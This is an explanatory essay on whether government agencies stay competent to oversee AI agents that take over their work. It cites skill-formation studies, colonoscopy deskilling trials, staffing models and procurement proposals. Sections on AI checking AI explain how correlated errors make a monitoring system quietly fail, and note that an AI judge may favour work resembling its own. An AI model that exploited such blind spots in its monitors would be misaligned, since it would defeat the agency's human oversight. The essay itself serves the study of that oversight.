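In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over the work. Part of their argument is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people who expect AI to do a job in future have less reason to learn it now, and employers have less reason to train them. A student who expects software to handle tax disputes within ten years may decide not to spend five years studying tax law. Skills could therefore become scarce before any AI system can replace them. Kulveit and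 colleagues also warn that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. Disinvestment requires only that people expect such progress. If progress stalled, a shortage of tax lawyers would push up their pay and attract students again, though the new lawyers would take years to train.

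### What a checker needs to know

Kelman answered similar worries about contractors by arguing that judging work is easier than doing it. This is also true of some work agencies might give to AI. For example, a simple program can confirm that a payment matches the published rate, even if nobody knows how the agent arrived at the amount.

Checking other work takes more judgment. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) divides programming into writing code, reading it, finding errors in it and understanding the ideas behind it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to need less skill at writing the details as AI does more of it, but consider the other three skills important for supervising AI. A checker therefore needs only part of what a programmer knows. Likewise, an official who checks benefit decisions can forget how to fill in the forms, but has to notice when an agent has applied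 the wrong rule.

Kelman's defence also relied on officials continuing to do the agency's own work, as when tax officials keep auditing while a firm rebuilds their computers. AI agents weaken this defence because they might take over the auditing itself.

### Programmers who learned with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less from unfamiliar work when AI helps them do it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. They randomly gave half of the programmers an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

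The programmers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells AI programming tools, so the result is unfavorable to its own products. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

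What people asked the assistant to do seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
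| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. This counts against the strict claim that competence comes only from doing, because five of those 12 had let the assistant write code for them. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

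The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which do not require them to think about what to ask. In the study's first trial run, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and after the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. An agency that told its staff to keep practising without AI might have the same problem.

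### Doctors who used AI

The programmers were learning something new, but an agency also has to worry that people may lose skills they already have. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel to look for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can now analyze the camera's video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

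Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures that doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

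A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| Measure | at least one adenoma | at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
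| Experienced doctors without AI, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors without AI, before and after | not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of patients while they had the software, so it helped them at the time but had no clear lasting effect.

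The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be encouraging for an agency that wants to take work back from AI, but an agency that keeps its AI and asks officials to check a few cases by hand is closer to the Polish situation.

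Neither study settles the question. The Polish study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The Norwegian trial could have missed a moderate loss, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. Its less experienced doctors also had well over a year to improve between the first and last phases, and any improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI.

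Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned with detection software did better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

### From clinics and code to government offices

None of these experiments involved officials. Two studies that Shen and Tamkin summarise tested tasks closer to officials' work. In one, AI helped people write things such as emails and performance reviews, but they did no better when they later worked alone. In the other, consultants without technical training could analyse data with AI, but not once they lost access to it. Both studies suggest that people can produce good work with AI without learning to do it themselves, but neither shows that people lose skills they already have.

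Officials could lose their skills more easily than programmers or doctors. The doctors in both studies still performed every colonoscopy, while an agent that decides a claim from start to finish leaves the official with nothing to practise. Officials also get less feedback. Faulty code often fails at once, but an official who wrongly approves a claim may never hear about it. This lack of feedback may also mean that officials gain little skill from years of practice, in which case they would lose less by delegating than it seems.

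The loss would also be hard to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data employers collect on AI show how people use the skills they have, but reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. An agency could check for a loss of skill fairly cheaply by having its staff decide a set of past cases without AI each year and comparing the scores over time.

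### Where future experts would train

An agency may well use AI to replace some of its staff and assist the rest. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, model this by dividing an agency into routine staff and experts. In simplified form:

routine output = a × (routine staff) + b × (AI), up to the amount of routine work there is

expert output = c × (experts) × (1 + σ × AI)

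Here a, b and c are the amounts each unit of staff or AI produces, and σ is the boost AI gives an expert. AI's output is added to that of routine staff, so AI can replace them. But AI multiplies the output of experts, which makes each one more valuable and gives the agency a reason to hire more.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 clerks who each decide 1,000 claims a year, and 20 experts who each settle 50 disputes. AI takes over 80,000 of the claims, so the office needs only 20 clerks. AI also lets each expert settle 75 disputes instead of 50.

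The model leaves out how experts are trained, but in practice many of them would once have been clerks. Suppose two experts leave each year and the office promotes clerks to replace them. It used to promote two of its 100 clerks a year, but now it has to promote two of 20. If it grows to 30 experts and they leave at the same rate, it has to promote three of the 20. It can no longer be as selective, and the people it promotes will have spent less time on ordinary claims. Contracting out junior work caused a similar problem, but the agency could at least recruit from the contractor.

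Pieroni and Rossello Roig also examined US federal employment from 2019 to 2024. In agencies where the mix of jobs shifted towards occupations that AI could affect, the share of routine staff fell and the share of experts rose. The link was stronger when they counted as experts only professionals with at least ten years' service, whom an agency would take longest to replace. These results provide little evidence about AI itself, because the measure gives each occupation a fixed score. An agency that replaced clerks with analysts for any reason could score higher without using any AI, and the researchers say clearly that they did not measure AI use.

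They see some value in rules that protect jobs, because such rules keep people available to correct AI's errors while it is still unreliable. But they would let the protected number of posts fall after each successful use of AI:

protected posts = (original posts) × e^(−φ × number of successes)

With φ at 0.2, 100 protected posts fall to 82 after one success and to 20 after eight. These cuts make sense if the posts exist only to catch errors, but if they also train future experts, the office loses that training just as it comes to rely on AI most. It could instead keep some junior posts for training and judge them by what people learn, as hospitals do with junior doctors.

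### How AI differs from a contractor

In the earlier cases where governments took work back, people elsewhere had kept doing it. The MOD borrowed submarine designers from the United States, and NASA hired its contractors' staff. If AI agents took over a kind of work in every government and company, there might be nobody left to borrow or hire. Kelman's suggestion of paying an outside adviser would also fail if the adviser relied on the same AI.

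People who do the work can report what is wrong with it. The Coast Guard learned of some faults in its patrol boats because Michael DeKort, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, complained. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* predicts that government AI systems will not expose wrongdoing unless someone designs them to.

In other ways, AI should be easier to oversee than a contractor. An agency can have an AI agent decide 10,000 old claims again overnight to see whether it gets them right, which it cannot ask a firm to do. It can also change one fact in a claim and see whether the decision changes, to test whether the agent is applying the rule properly.

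*AI and Civil Service Purges* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, points out that replacing one AI system with another is much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of officials. They see this as a danger, since a president could redirect a whole agency with a single instruction. But easy replacement also weakens a supplier's hold over the government, as the Pentagon found when it moved from Claude to rival models within months. That move did not show that the Pentagon could do without AI, and changing suppliers does not restore human skills.

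Expertise built into software is also easy to copy. A human expert takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time, while a small town could use the same AI system as a national ministry. The Lawfare scholars ask whether AI could give courts and Congress expertise comparable to the executive branch's. If so, AI might improve oversight in places that never had enough experts, even as it weakens the skills of agencies that did.

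### AI systems that check one another

The strongest reply to the argument is that a government could have AI check AI. How well this works depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Let e be the share of claims that the first system gets wrong. Of those errors, let c be the share that the second system would also make, and m the share of the rest that it misses for other reasons. The share of all claims with an undetected error is

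e × (c + (1 − c) × m)

Suppose the benefits office gives all 100,000 claims to an agent that gets 2 percent of them wrong, and the checking system misses 10 percent of the errors it would not have made itself.

| Share of errors common to both systems | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | 200 |
| 25% | 1,350 | 650 |
| 50% | 900 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 180 | 1,820 |

Two independent systems would leave only one wrong decision in 500. But the office sees only the errors that the second system catches. In the last row it finds 180 errors, a tenth as many as in the first, and might conclude that its agent had become more accurate when the check had stopped working. To find out which has happened, it needs correct answers from a source other than the two systems.

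Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee an independent check. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that the government uses. An agency could buy an agent from one company and a tool to check its work from another, and both could run on the same model.

A checking system must also be able to recognise good work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65 percent in October 2026 when Epoch held them to the standard it expects of people. In November 2026 Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later test met Epoch's standard for its employees. A model that falls short at a task may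 still judge it well, as Kelman argued about officials, so these scores are not conclusive evidence of how well AI can check AI.

The Epoch tests come from one organisation, and benefit claims have clearer right answers than research plans do. Where there is no clear right answer, as when an agency compares bids, an AI judge might also favour work that resembles its own, so a better bid from a human engineer could lose. The agency could use a different model as the judge, but bidders would soon try to find out which one and use it to write their bids.

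### AI as the buyer

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI agents to do the buying as well as the work. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government. Agents would identify what an agency needs, search the market, recommend the type of contract and answer bidders' questions. They would then negotiate with the suppliers' own agents, within limits on price and risk that the agency sets. This could help a small town that has never had a proper purchasing team.

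Both sides in the dispute over hands-on knowledge took for granted that the agency's own people do the buying. This plan would also remove that safeguard, because AI would do much of the buying too. An official would still set the price limit, but someone who has neither done the work nor bought it recently would have little idea what the limit should be.

The plan would have agencies pay AI suppliers for results. A city might pay a company to decide each building permit application within five days, with at least 97 percent of decisions legally correct. The Air Force's TSPR contracts were meant to work in a similar way. In both cases the buyer saves money by not supervising the work, but needs a good specification and a way to confirm the result.

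Permits suit the approach better than satellites do. A city decides thousands of permits, so it can spot a poor supplier within months and replace it, whereas the Air Force had to wait years for a single satellite. TSPR's best example, the AMRAAM missile, was also already in production. Ilves and colleagues also want the government to own the part of the system that contains the legal rules, the audit records and the means to shut an agent down, an arrangement that had no equivalent in TSPR.

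The city still has to find out whether 97 percent of the permits are right. Suppose it issues 20,000 a year. The contract then allows 600 mistakes, and wrongly refusing a garden shed counts the same as approving a staircase that will collapse. An expert could decide a random sample of 400 permits again, which would take 100 working days at four a day. If the expert agreed with 97 percent of them, the true figure could still be between about 95 and 99 percent, so the city would not know whether the supplier had met its target. The expert would also have to be able to decide permits without the agent.

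The proposed payments could also create bad incentives. Ilves and colleagues suggest paying some suppliers partly for each violation they detect, which rewards suppliers for flagging too many. The company that vetted people for US security clearances had an incentive to investigate too little, because part of its pay depended on how many investigations it completed. Ilves and colleagues recognise the problem but don't say how to pay for automated results without creating perverse incentives. They also ask, without answering, how governments can prevent over-reliance on AI and preserve human judgement. The savings they promise depend on solving both problems.

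### When the argument holds

The argument is most convincing for work in which mistakes stay hidden for years, such as judging whether a chemical plant is safe. An agency that gave nearly all such work to AI would have few results to learn from, and if other countries had done the same, it would have nobody to ask. The argument is least convincing when anyone can see a bad result and another supplier is available. For most government work, whether agencies stay competent to oversee AI probably depends on whether people keep doing some of the work themselves.

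An AI agent could also become so much more accurate than any official that, when the two disagreed, the official would usually be wrong. Having people review individual claims would then add little, but the office would still need people who understood the rules well enough to tell whether the agent was working toward the right result, especially after a change in the law.

Until then, an office can keep its competence at a modest cost. Suppose the benefits office has officials decide a random 5,000 of its 100,000 claims before running the agent on them. This takes five people. If the agent is wrong on 2 percent of claims, comparing its decisions with the officials' would measure its error rate to within about 0.4 of a percentage point, provided the officials are right. The office would also learn how many errors its checking system misses, and five trainees a year could learn on real claims.

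The claims have to be chosen at random. *The Agentic State* would have agents pass only unusual cases to people, so new officials would rarely see an ordinary claim, and nobody would check the claims that an agent got wrong but did not pass on. The office would also have to make sure that the five officials did not quietly use AI themselves, as some of Shen and Tamkin's volunteers did.

Delegation therefore does not have to end the practice that oversight depends on, but budget pressure might. Five people deciding claims that software can decide for almost nothing would look like duplication to someone looking for savings. NASA dropped its second inspection of the Shuttle's tiles for the same reason.
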